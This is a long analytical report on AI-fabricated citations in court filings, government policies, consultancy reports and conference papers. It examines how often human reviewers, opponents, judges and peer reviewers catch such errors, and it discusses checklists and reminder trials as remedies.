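The best-known record of these failures is Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each entry is one decision, which can cover several filings and many false citations.

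The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184. By November 23, it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The number of new cases may have started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for a little over half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, but some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, 944 entries predate 2026, yet the database held only 712 in late December 2025. In that case, he must have added at least 230 older decisions afterwards, and the counts for the latest quarters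 will probably grow in the same way.

Most entries have little to do with professional sign-off because the filer had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries in the database's own download on October 12, 2026. Of 1,492 US decisions, 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. US decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many of the decisions involving lawyers ended in a warning, and Charlotin marks only 116 of the 587 as having led to a professional sanction.

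### Which lawyers get caught

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, looked up the law firms behind 114 US cases in the database, dated from June 2023 to October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the false material in 56% of cases and the defence in 31%.

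Small and solo practices may account for most of the fabricated-citation cases because they check their work less well than large firms, or because they file most of the AI-assisted briefs. Large firms have more junior staff to look up cases, and Pfefferkorn notes how hard overworked lawyers in small offices find it to stand behind every word. She also describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If those practices file about 90% of AI-assisted briefs, they would make up about 90% of the cases even if every firm were equally careful. Separating the two explanations would require the number of AI-assisted filings by firms of each size, which nobody has.

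Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the cases, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days.

### Drafters and signatories

The lawyer who uses the AI tool is in the best position to check its output, but may believe that the tool has already checked it. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings. The lawyer who had used the AI said she thought, wrongly, that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal research service, and that it checked citations itself.

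A second lawyer's signature doesn't necessarily mean that a second lawyer checked the filing. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, the judge could not find six of the cases the parties had cited, four in two filings by the city and two in a filing by the plaintiff. Each filing had two signatures, one from the out-of-state lawyer who had drafted it and one from a local lawyer, whom the court's rules make responsible for the conduct of the case.

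The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order*, issued in June 2026, records what each of the four had done:

- The plaintiff's drafter used an AI drafting program called First Drafts and did not verify the cases it supplied.
- The plaintiff's local lawyer discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but did not check the citations.
- The city's drafter relied on an AI research tool, although her own firm's policy required her to verify its output. She told the judge that the tool covered the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, and later contradicted herself.
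- The city's local lawyer did not see the filings beforehand. He had previously let his colleague add his signature to documents he had not read.

Neither local lawyer knew that AI was involved, and none of the four lawyers looked up the cited cases. The judge called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". She fined all four, removed them from the case and barred the two drafters from her district's courts for two years.

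Firms with much more elaborate procedures have failed too. On April 9, 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm admitted in a letter to the bankruptcy court that the motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The firm requires lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI, and tells them in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also has a separate procedure for reviewing citations.

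Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) quotes the letter at length. According to the letter, the lawyers did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review missed both the AI errors and others that seemed to be at least partly human. This failure differs from the one in *Withers* because the firm says a review took place, so someone may have looked at false citations and let them through. It is unclear from the letter how many of the sources the reviewers opened.

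### Opponents

In court, unlike in a hospital or a company, an outsider has a strong reason to find mistakes. A lawyer who finds an invented case in the other side's brief can use it to weaken that side's argument and credibility. Sullivan & Cromwell learned of its errors from the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner.

Opposing lawyers often miss fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in one party's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and had not read the result before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to award anything to the opposing lawyers, who had not alerted it to the false quotations and seem to have learned about them from the court.

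The lawyers in *Withers* didn't point out the other side's invented cases either. All four learned about the ones in their own filings from the judge's order, even though the plaintiff had filed a response to one of the city's faulty briefs.

This check can be uneven. Lat reports in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that Boies Schiller, which had an AI error of its own in 2025, later failed to catch AI errors in a filing by another firm on its side of a case. Perhaps lawyers read an opponent's brief with more suspicion than an ally's. One firm's record is too little to establish that, but a company could easily test it by telling some of its reviewers to read a draft as if a competitor had written it.

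### Judges

A judge has to decide whether the cited law supports the argument, and judges or law clerks discovered many of the known fabricated citations when they looked up a case and couldn't find it.

The result was nearly worse in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), which is separate from the State Farm matter above, where the special master said he had almost put false material from a brief in an order. One of the plaintiff's lawyers had used AI to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who wrote the brief from it. Nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The special master, Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, wrote that the authorities had left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)". He discovered the problem only when he looked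 them up to learn more.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. US judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, so a judge who signs one is in much the same position as a pharmacist who approves an AI-drafted policy.

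In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed the judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*. Charlotin attributes AI use in that case to both a lawyer and a judge, and records one invented case and one misstated legal rule. In an Indian case he dates to January 2026, he lists a judge as the only AI user and counts four invented cases.

### Why the database gives no catch rate

The database leaves out fake citations that lawyers delete before filing. It also leaves out those that nobody notices afterwards or that no judge writes about, so the number of entries is roughly:

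entries = faulty drafts × share filed uncorrected × share of those that lead to an entry

Only the number of entries is known. Suppose that US lawyers have produced 20,000 AI-assisted drafts with at least one fabricated citation (an invented figure), and treat the 587 US entries involving lawyers as one filing each:

- If half of the faulty filings led to an entry, lawyers filed about 1,170 of them and corrected or discarded 94% of the faulty drafts.
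- If only 1 in 20 led to an entry, lawyers filed about 11,700 and corrected or discarded just 41%.

Surveys of AI use help only a little in estimating the number of faulty drafts, because a lawyer who uses AI to summarise emails but never to draft briefs would still count as a user. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that 63% of lawyers in a 2025 Thomson Reuters survey used AI at work, but only 12% did so regularly. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) in a 2026 survey said they used it.

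*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million cases that began after January 1, 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher because opponents and judges miss some false citations. Even if every false citation had been found, the rate would be a poor measure of how well lawyers' sign-off catches them, because it includes people without lawyers and most of the 40 million cases may contain no AI-drafted document.

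The share of filed errors that are discovered is just as uncertain. Most documents in a lawsuit probably get much less scrutiny than those a judge must rule on, and many cases settle before a judge reads the briefs closely. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained any hallucinations, but Charlotin's citation checker found at least two.

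Some lawyers also try to fix errors quietly after filing. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), two immigration lawyers filed a motion to correct their earlier papers. A federal appeals court later suspended them from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised in that motion. If the judges had accepted the correction, the case would probably never have entered the database.

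Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Fake citations may well cause the courts relatively little trouble, but a low case count doesn't imply that lawyers catch most of them.

### Audits of earlier filings

After a fabricated citation is discovered in one filing, lawyers sometimes recheck everything else they have filed in the same case. These reviews come closest to measuring what everyone had missed, because they also cover filings that nobody had questioned.

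In *Withers*, after the judge identified two invented cases in one filing, the plaintiff's local lawyer made a chart of every citation in her side's filings since the case had reached the Mississippi court. She found one of the invented cases in another filing, and found that several other filings misrepresented the law, in one instance with a fake quotation. The judge and the lawyers on both sides had apparently missed these additional errors until then. The order does not give the total number of citations, so an error rate can't be calculated.

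According to Wilbur, Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked all its filings for Prince Global and found some clerical errors, but reported no AI errors outside the original motion. It listed about 40 corrections, many of them to wrong page or volume numbers. Above the Law says they were spread over the motion, the petition, two other motions and several declarations. The firm had an interest in reporting that the problem was confined to one document, but its opponent was by then checking its work, and the firm would have been very embarrassed if another fake had been found.

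A lawyer who has filed one invented case has probably been careless elsewhere, so an audit of that lawyer's work will tend to find more errors than an audit of the average lawyer's. The plaintiff's drafter in *Withers*, for example, apologised to the judge in January 2026. Two months later, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained nonexistent cases and statutes.

Courts could still learn much more from these audits with little extra work. If a judge required the lawyer to report the number of citations checked as well as the number found false, the court could see how common false citations are in that lawyer's signed filings. Many firms presumably also keep old versions of their documents. An auditor could calculate the lawyer's catch rate by comparing the AI's first draft with the signed brief and counting how many false citations the lawyer removed and how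 many remained.

### Corrected briefs that were still wrong

One might expect lawyers to catch nearly everything once a judge has told them that their brief contains fake cases. Several did not.

In *Lacey*, Wilner asked the lawyers about two citations he could not find in a brief that had about nine errors. They sent back a revised brief without those two, but at least six of the other errors remained, so their second review removed hardly anything he had not pointed out.

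In a New York appeal, the opponent found six nonexistent cases in a lawyer's opening brief. The lawyer called them citation or formatting errors in a response that cited more fake cases. In the next brief, the lawyer acknowledged "a serious error" but again cited fake cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association. In June 2026, Masnick reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, had also filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

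Lawyers correcting a filing sometimes remove only the visible sign of the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a Delaware lawyer deleted the quotation marks around fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers removed the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up.

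Some of these lawyers may have been hiding mistakes they knew about, which would be dishonesty rather than poor review. The revised *Lacey* brief is harder to explain that way, because leaving six errors in a document that the special master was already checking could only hurt the client. It seems more likely that the lawyers treated his question as a request to fix two citations. An organisation that finds one fabricated source in a signed document should therefore have every source in it rechecked, preferably by someone other than the person who approved it.

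### From invented cases to false quotations

The errors seem to be changing. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law.

Charlotin's entries fit this description. He records the kinds of error in nearly every decision, so it is possible to compare the decisions involving lawyers that he listed for two short periods in 2026. (One January case appears twice in his list and counts once here.)

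| | January 13–26 | May 19–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions involving lawyers | 17 | 20 |
| With at least one invented case | 16 (94%) | 14 (70%) |
| With a false quotation or misstated law | 7 (41%) | 15 (75%) |

Many decisions fall into both of the last two rows. The numbers are small, and Charlotin or the courts may just have begun to describe errors in more detail. Invented cases were still common in May. But one would expect a shift towards subtler errors if AI tools increasingly search real databases, or if more lawyers now check that each case exists.

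A real case cited for something it does not say is harder to catch at sign-off than a fabricated one, because the lawyer has to read the case and not just look it up. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that the case will appear in a citation database search, and that a quick skim may show that it deals with a related area of law.

Opponents and judges face the same difficulty, so a smaller share of these errors probably comes to light. In *Noland*, for example, most of the false quotations were attributed to real cases, and the opposing lawyers missed them. Judges may also take these errors less seriously when they do find them. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority responded to phantom quotations with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Errors may therefore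 have fallen by less than the recent drop in Charlotin's numbers.

### Cases where nobody proved that AI was involved

In most of these decisions, the court did not identify an AI tool. Vaquill found that Charlotin lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and names one in only 117. Sometimes the judge had to infer that AI was involved. In December 2025, the judge who later decided *Withers* sanctioned another Mississippi lawyer more than $20,000 over fabricated citations and quotations. She wrote only that she was highly suspicious that the lawyer had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The barrister Matthew Lee's similar list for the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October 2026 and includes suspected as well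 as confirmed ones.

When a filing cites an invented case with a plausible name, court and date, AI is by far the most likely explanation, since few lawyers would make one up deliberately. AI is a less certain explanation for a misquotation or a misread decision. Lawyers made those mistakes long before ChatGPT, and Sullivan & Cromwell attributed some of its errors at least partly to people. As invented cases become a smaller share of recorded errors, it will be harder to tell which errors came from an AI draft and which the lawyer added.

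## Fabricated sources in published reports, government policies and research papers

Governments and consultancies have also published documents citing sources that do not exist. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI hallucinations have embarrassed governments. South Africa's draft AI policy is among the best-known examples.

These cases are harder to investigate than court filings, because a policy or consultancy report often carries only the organisation's name. Outsiders seldom learn who approved it or what that person checked. Research papers are easier to study as a group, because their reference lists are fairly standard in form, so researchers can search thousands of them for fabricated sources.

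### Seven footnotes in a US health policy

In late June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the rules for its teen pregnancy prevention grants, according to *Hennepin County v. HHS* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represents some of the organisations suing over the change. The new funding notices required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles in support.

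Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked up all seven. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets out what she found:

- Two of the articles did not exist in any journal.
- Three named real authors but the wrong journals. Those authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, and the real articles did not support the notices' claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions.
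- She did not challenge the other two.

Anyone who searched the named journals for the seven titles would have found all five faulty citations without reading any articles. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone at HHS ran that search before the department issued the notices.

In August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that references like these are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He suspected that HHS staff had used AI but did not find that they had. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) partly blocked the policy while the case continues. The citations were only one of his concerns, and he also found that HHS had not explained several of its new conditions.

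Crosscheck points out that the false citations appeared where HHS most needed evidence. The law reserves 75% of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous studies have shown to work, yet HHS acknowledged in the notices a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. This would make sense if an AI system drafted the footnotes, because a model asked for studies that support a claim may be more likely to invent them when few real ones exist. One case can't establish that, but a reviewer with time to check only a few citations would do well to start with those behind the newest or most surprising claims.

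### Two consultancy reports

The accounting firm KPMG published a report in October 2025 on how organisations use AI agents. It had withdrawn the report by mid-June 2026, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026). The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions of their use of AI were wrong.

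GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, identified the errors and attributed them to AI. KPMG was still investigating when it withdrew the report. A reviewer can search a database for a cited article, but no database lists what UBS does with AI. To check these claims, a reviewer would have had to find the bank's own account of its systems or ask the bank.

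Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is the clearest case of AI use. The employment department published it in July 2025 and replaced it in October, after Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had told journalists about fabricated references. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. According to Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, GPTZero found problems in more than 30 of the report's 141 citations and classed 19 as hallucinated. Deloitte refunded about A$98,000, according to Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. Both Deloitte and the department had let the original report through.

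The table adds a fourth case, a 2025 report on children's health by a US presidential commission. HealthDay says the report relied in part on references that appeared to be AI-generated.

| Document | What was false | Who found it | How long it stood | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS funding notices | 5 of 7 citations on body literacy | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Under two months | A judge's suspicion |
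| KPMG report | Claims about at least four organisations | GPTZero | About eight months | GPTZero's conclusion |
| Deloitte report | 19 of 141 citations, by GPTZero's count | A university researcher | About three months | Deloitte's disclosure |
| Children's health report | Some of its references | Journalists | About a week | Journalists' suspicion |

Outsiders found the errors in all four cases, and most of them had a strong reason to look. The plaintiffs wanted to overturn the HHS policy, GPTZero sells citation checks, and journalists were bound to examine a prominent government report. An internal policy or a minor consultancy report may never have such a reader. The four cases are therefore weak evidence of how common fabricated sources are, and false citations in obscure documents could remain undetected for much longer than eight months.

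### 100 fabricated citations at NeurIPS

Research conferences allow a more systematic search for fabricated sources. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each after review by at least three researchers. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of them. Its software flagged every citation it could not find online, and staff then examined those by hand.

Shmatko and colleagues listed 100 confirmed fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. They counted only errors typical of AI and rare in human writing, such as invented authors or a title blended from several real ones, and excluded mistakes a person might make, such as misspellings and dead links. The true number is probably higher, because they say they found hundreds of such citations and list only 100.

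GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding fakes, but it published every citation on its list with the reason for the verdict, so anyone can check them. At least one entry is debatable. The researchers who wrote one paper replied that they had made a mistake in generating a reference, and supplied the real work they had meant to cite. That work has a different title and mostly different authors, so a reader who looked up the published reference would have found nothing.

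Ansari sorted the 100 citations by type. Sixty-six were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details. Four gave the identifier of an unrelated real paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link might have been reassured to find a real paper. Ansari classified all the citations alone, and another reader might have classified some differently.

Some of the fakes should have been obvious without a search. One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", another credited "John Doe and Jane Smith", and several had identifiers ending in "XXXX". Neither the authors nor the reviewers removed them, which suggests that nobody read some of the reference lists carefully.

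One of the 100 false references had also appeared in a 2024 preprint, a paper posted online before formal publication. Ansari suggests that an AI model learned the reference from that preprint. However, the preprint and the NeurIPS paper have the same subject and the same unusual name, NFL-BA, so the preprint looks like an earlier version of the paper. If it is, the authors probably copied the reference from their own draft. Later versions of the preprint corrected the reference, but the conference paper did not. Organisations that keep several versions of a document can easily correct an error in one and leave it in another.

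### Nearly 300 papers at ACL conferences

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. The papers contained about 740,000 citations, far too many to check by hand, so the researchers narrowed them down in stages:

1. Software extracted each reference from the PDF files.
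2. It kept references that mentioned arXiv, a large preprint website, or the ACL family of conferences, because good databases exist for both.
3. It compared each title with those databases and flagged any without a close match. This left 4,104 citations in 2,950 papers.
4. The researchers searched for the flagged works themselves and stopped at the first fabrication in each paper.

Of the flagged papers, 295 (10%) contained confirmed fabrications. Most of the other 90% were false alarms, caused for example by software misreading a title. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.7%.

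These figures do not show that EMNLP's reviewers were worse than those at NeurIPS. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find the work or if at least two of its main details were wrong, whether or not the error looked typical of AI. They also caution that authors may have copied a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager, so a fabricated reference does not always mean that they used AI.

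About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flagged citations, which are hard to find with a spot check. A typical paper in the collection has 39 references. If one is fabricated and a reviewer looks up five at random, she has a 13% chance of picking the fake. With two fakes, her chance of picking at least one is 24%. An organisation that relies on such spot checks would therefore miss most documents with one or two fabricated sources, even if its reviewers recognised every fake they looked up.

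### From 3 to 17 at the SIGCSE symposium

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 113,588 references in papers on computing education published since 2021. They selected 464 of these to check by hand. Some had titles that matched a real paper but authors that did not. The rest cited a computing education venue but had titles that the software could not find.

One researcher searched online for each cited work, and a second checked those the first could not find. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches failed to find it and it contained demonstrably false details. Thirty references in 14 papers met this standard.

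At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the main conference in computing education, the number of confirmed fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The number of papers containing them rose from three to seven (2.3% of papers in 2026), an increase that could easily be chance. Denny and colleagues found no confirmed fabrications in papers from 2021 to 2024, which is a better reason to blame AI.

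Denny and colleagues' results also suggest that other searches miss many fabricated references. In 17 of the 30 fabricated references, the title was real but some or all of the authors were invented. Sakai and colleagues' software would have accepted such a reference as soon as it found the title. Denny and colleagues looked specifically for mismatched authors, so these references are probably overrepresented in their results. Even so, the number of affected ACL papers could be well above 295.

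### How 17% became 0.14%

Searches for fabricated sources can also report far too many. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* greatly overestimated the fabrication rate in 50 survey papers on language models, putting it at 17%. The corrected version explains the error.

The original software read references from PDF files, where spaces between words sometimes disappear. When a reference's identifier ran into the web address after it, the software treated the two as one identifier, failed to find it and recorded the reference as fabricated. It also counted pieces of tables and captions as references. It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained a third of all the references.

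For the re-audit, the researcher took the references from the authors' source files, which avoids most of these problems. Software confirmed 8,645 of the 9,012 references that could be checked. After a manual review of the doubtful ones, 13 fabrications remained, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08–0.25%).

The first version of the audit had flagged 939 citations, but none of the 13 that were actually fabricated. Most of the flagged citations were to real works that the software had misread. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the software had extracted no references, and it missed the other four as well.

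The re-audit has its own weakness, because an AI assistant helped prepare the verdicts and only one person reviewed them. But even if all four unresolved references were fabricated, the rate would be just 0.19%.

This is a reason to distrust any high rate that comes straight from software. It matters less for the NeurIPS, ACL and SIGCSE figures, because people examined the flagged citations before counting them. Manual checks remove false alarms but can't recover fakes that the software never flagged. In the re-audit, the first automated pass classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real papers. Two carried the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted. One of these cited the well-known paper Self-Refine, but with invented authors and extra words in the title.

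### Escape rates and catch rates

Every fabricated reference in a published paper got past the paper's authors and, at these conferences, past several reviewers. The figures measure the share of published documents or references that contain an error, which can be called an escape rate. This rate depends on how many errors the drafts contained as well as on the share that checking caught. As with court filings, nobody knows how many false references the authors deleted before publication, so the same escape rate could result from very careful or very careless checking.

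Figures from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, show how wide the range is. They estimate that 0.39% of references in papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 were fabricated. They also cite experiments in which AI models made up between 20% and 91% of the citations they supplied. Take the low figure of 20%, and suppose that all the fakes came from AI:

- If authors took 2.5% of their references from AI, 0.5% of the references in drafts were fake, and people caught 22% of the fakes.
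- If authors took 20% of their references from AI, 4% were fake, and people caught 90%.

Both shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

For the same reason, the escape rate can rise without reviewers getting worse. The share of affected ACL papers rose about ninefold in a year, which could have happened with no change in checking if authors took many more references from AI. Reviewers could even have caught a larger share of the fabricated references than before.

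An escape rate is still useful to readers, who care about the errors that remain. A reader of a 2025 EMNLP paper can use it to estimate that the chance of the paper containing a fabricated reference is at least 3.7%. Someone deciding whether human review is a good enough safeguard for a new AI tool needs the catch rate, because the new tool may make more or fewer errors than the tools those EMNLP authors used.

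### Following references from preprint to journal

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring what share of fabricated references in real papers gets caught, because they could compare some papers before and after journal review. They searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that no database contained.

They counted the increase since late 2022 in the share of titles they could not match as fabrications, without trying to decide which individual references were fake. Some titles have always been impossible to match, because of misprints or gaps in the databases, but their share was fairly stable until then. Software errors like those in the survey-paper audit would not distort the estimate unless they became more common over the same period. The estimate for arXiv, 0.39%, is of the same order as the re-audit's 0.14%, although the re-audit covers only one kind of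 paper.

The researchers then took 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references and checked the versions that journals later published. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Journals and authors had therefore removed only about 15%, less than the quarter to a third of planted errors that peer reviewers reported in experiments.

The 15% figure could understate what journals catch, because Zhao and colleagues could follow only preprints that a journal eventually published. If editors rejected the papers with the most fake references, those catches aren't counted. The figure could also be too high, because authors may have deleted some fake references without noticing they were fake when they cut or rewrote a passage. Nor does it measure how many fakes authors find when they first check an AI draft, because they had already missed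 these references when they posted the preprint.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated that about 79% of fabricated references got past arXiv's moderators, who screen papers before they appear. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so most of the other 21% were presumably in papers rejected for other faults.

Papers by larger teams had far fewer fabricated references than those by single authors or small teams. Perhaps when more people read a draft, one of them is more likely to know the literature and notice a fake. But larger teams may take fewer references from AI, or include more experienced researchers. The senior authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers.

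Conference organisers could measure reviewers' catch rates much more directly, because they hold both the submitted and the final version of each paper. They could search the submissions for fabricated references, confirm them by hand, and count how many the reviewers reported and how many were gone from the final version. This would not reveal fabricated references that authors had removed before submitting. GPTZero has already found more than 50 fabricated references in papers under review for ICLR, another large AI conference. Three to five reviewers had missed each one. The company now works with ICLR's organisers to check future submissions.

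## Training, checklists and other changes to how people review

When reviewers miss an error, organisations tend to respond with more training, a checklist or a sterner warning. Medical journals have tested these remedies on peer reviewers, often in randomised trials. Much of this research concerns details that papers leave out, so it also shows whether reviewers can learn to catch omissions.

The usual checklist is CONSORT, a guideline on what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and what side effects occurred.

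### A form with a question for every item

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested an online tool called COBPeer. The tool breaks eight parts of CONSORT into specific yes-or-no questions that the user must answer. The user also compares the trial's main outcome in the manuscript with the one in a public register, to check whether the researchers changed it. COBPeer then produces a report of what is missing.

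After some online training, 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial report each used the COBPeer tool to review one manuscript. The manuscripts had already gone through ordinary peer review at 24 journals, with an average of 2.5 reviewers each. Chauvin and colleagues compared both sets of reviews with the judgments of two experienced researchers, who found 421 items inadequate and 650 adequate. A single early-career researcher using COBPeer caught 84% of the inadequate items, while the usual reviewers of a manuscript together caught 19%.

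COBPeer users also raised more false alarms, wrongly marking 37% of the adequate items, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers. In a typical manuscript, a newcomer using COBPeer found three real problems and raised two false alarms. The usual reviewers criticised adequate items about as often as inadequate ones, so their comments were no better than chance at telling the two apart. This may be a little harsh on them, because the experts counted an omission only if it would seriously hinder later research, and a reviewer can reasonably ask for smaller details.

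The tool worked much better for some items than for others:

| Item | Problems caught with COBPeer | Problems caught in usual review | False alarms with COBPeer | False alarms in usual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| How staff were kept from foreseeing group assignments | 82% | 8% | 28% | 12% |
| Numbers of participants at each stage | 92% | 18% | 79% | 21% |
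| Side effects | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Change of main outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |

Users were good at judging whether a manuscript gave a registration number, which is a yes-or-no question. For side effects, they marked almost every manuscript as incomplete, which catches nearly all the omissions but does little to help an editor tell complete manuscripts from incomplete ones. A hospital's checklist for drug policies should therefore have reviewers name the test patients need before the first dose, rather than judge whether the policy covers safety adequately.

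The comparison favours COBPeer because its users had one task, had trained for it and knew they were in a study, whereas the usual reviewers had to judge the whole paper and nobody had prompted them to check these items. The gap between 84% and 19% therefore reflects the combined effect of the form, the training and the narrow task. Chauvin and colleagues asked users to finish within 30 minutes but did not monitor them, so it is uncertain how long the task took.

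### A reminder by email

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials of emailed reminders, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. In CONSORT-PR, seven journals emailed the reviewers of half the manuscripts a list of ten important CONSORT items and asked them to check each one. In SPIRIT-PR, one journal did the same with items from SPIRIT, a similar guideline for trial protocols, which are the detailed plans for trials. Assessors who did not know which reviewers had received the email then examined the published versions.

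| Trial | Published papers | Items adequately reported with reminder | Without reminder | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-PR | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| SPIRIT-PR | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the intervals make a large benefit unlikely. Even if the 2.7-point gain was real, it would have removed only about 8% of the inadequate items. The reminders did not noticeably delay the journals' decisions.

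A reviewer who gets a reminder still has to read it, remember the items, look for each one and decide to mention what is missing. With COBPeer, she can't finish without answering every question, so the share of items checked should be close to 100%. The specific points also help her recognise an incomplete description, and every problem she marks is added to the report automatically. The questions also prompt her to look for information she might not notice was missing if she only read the draft.

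Speich and colleagues note other possible explanations. Overworked reviewers may not want more tasks, and some may not have noticed the email, which arrived separately from the journal's usual instructions. Reviewers may also have asked for missing details that authors then didn't add. Speich and colleagues would have missed those requests because they measured the published papers, while Chauvin and colleagues measured what reviewers flagged.

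Speich and colleagues also cite a 2022 trial in which journals gave reviewers the main outcome from the trial register. This did not make published papers agree with the register more often. COBPeer users had to state whether the registered outcome matched the one in the manuscript, and they caught 61% of the changes.

No trial seems to have randomly assigned similar reviewers to either a reminder or a compulsory form. A compulsory form might work less well with repeated use. Each newcomer completed COBPeer for one manuscript, but a manager who signs 40 policies a month may start to tick "yes" without looking. Having reviewers enter the page and line where each item appears would make this harder.

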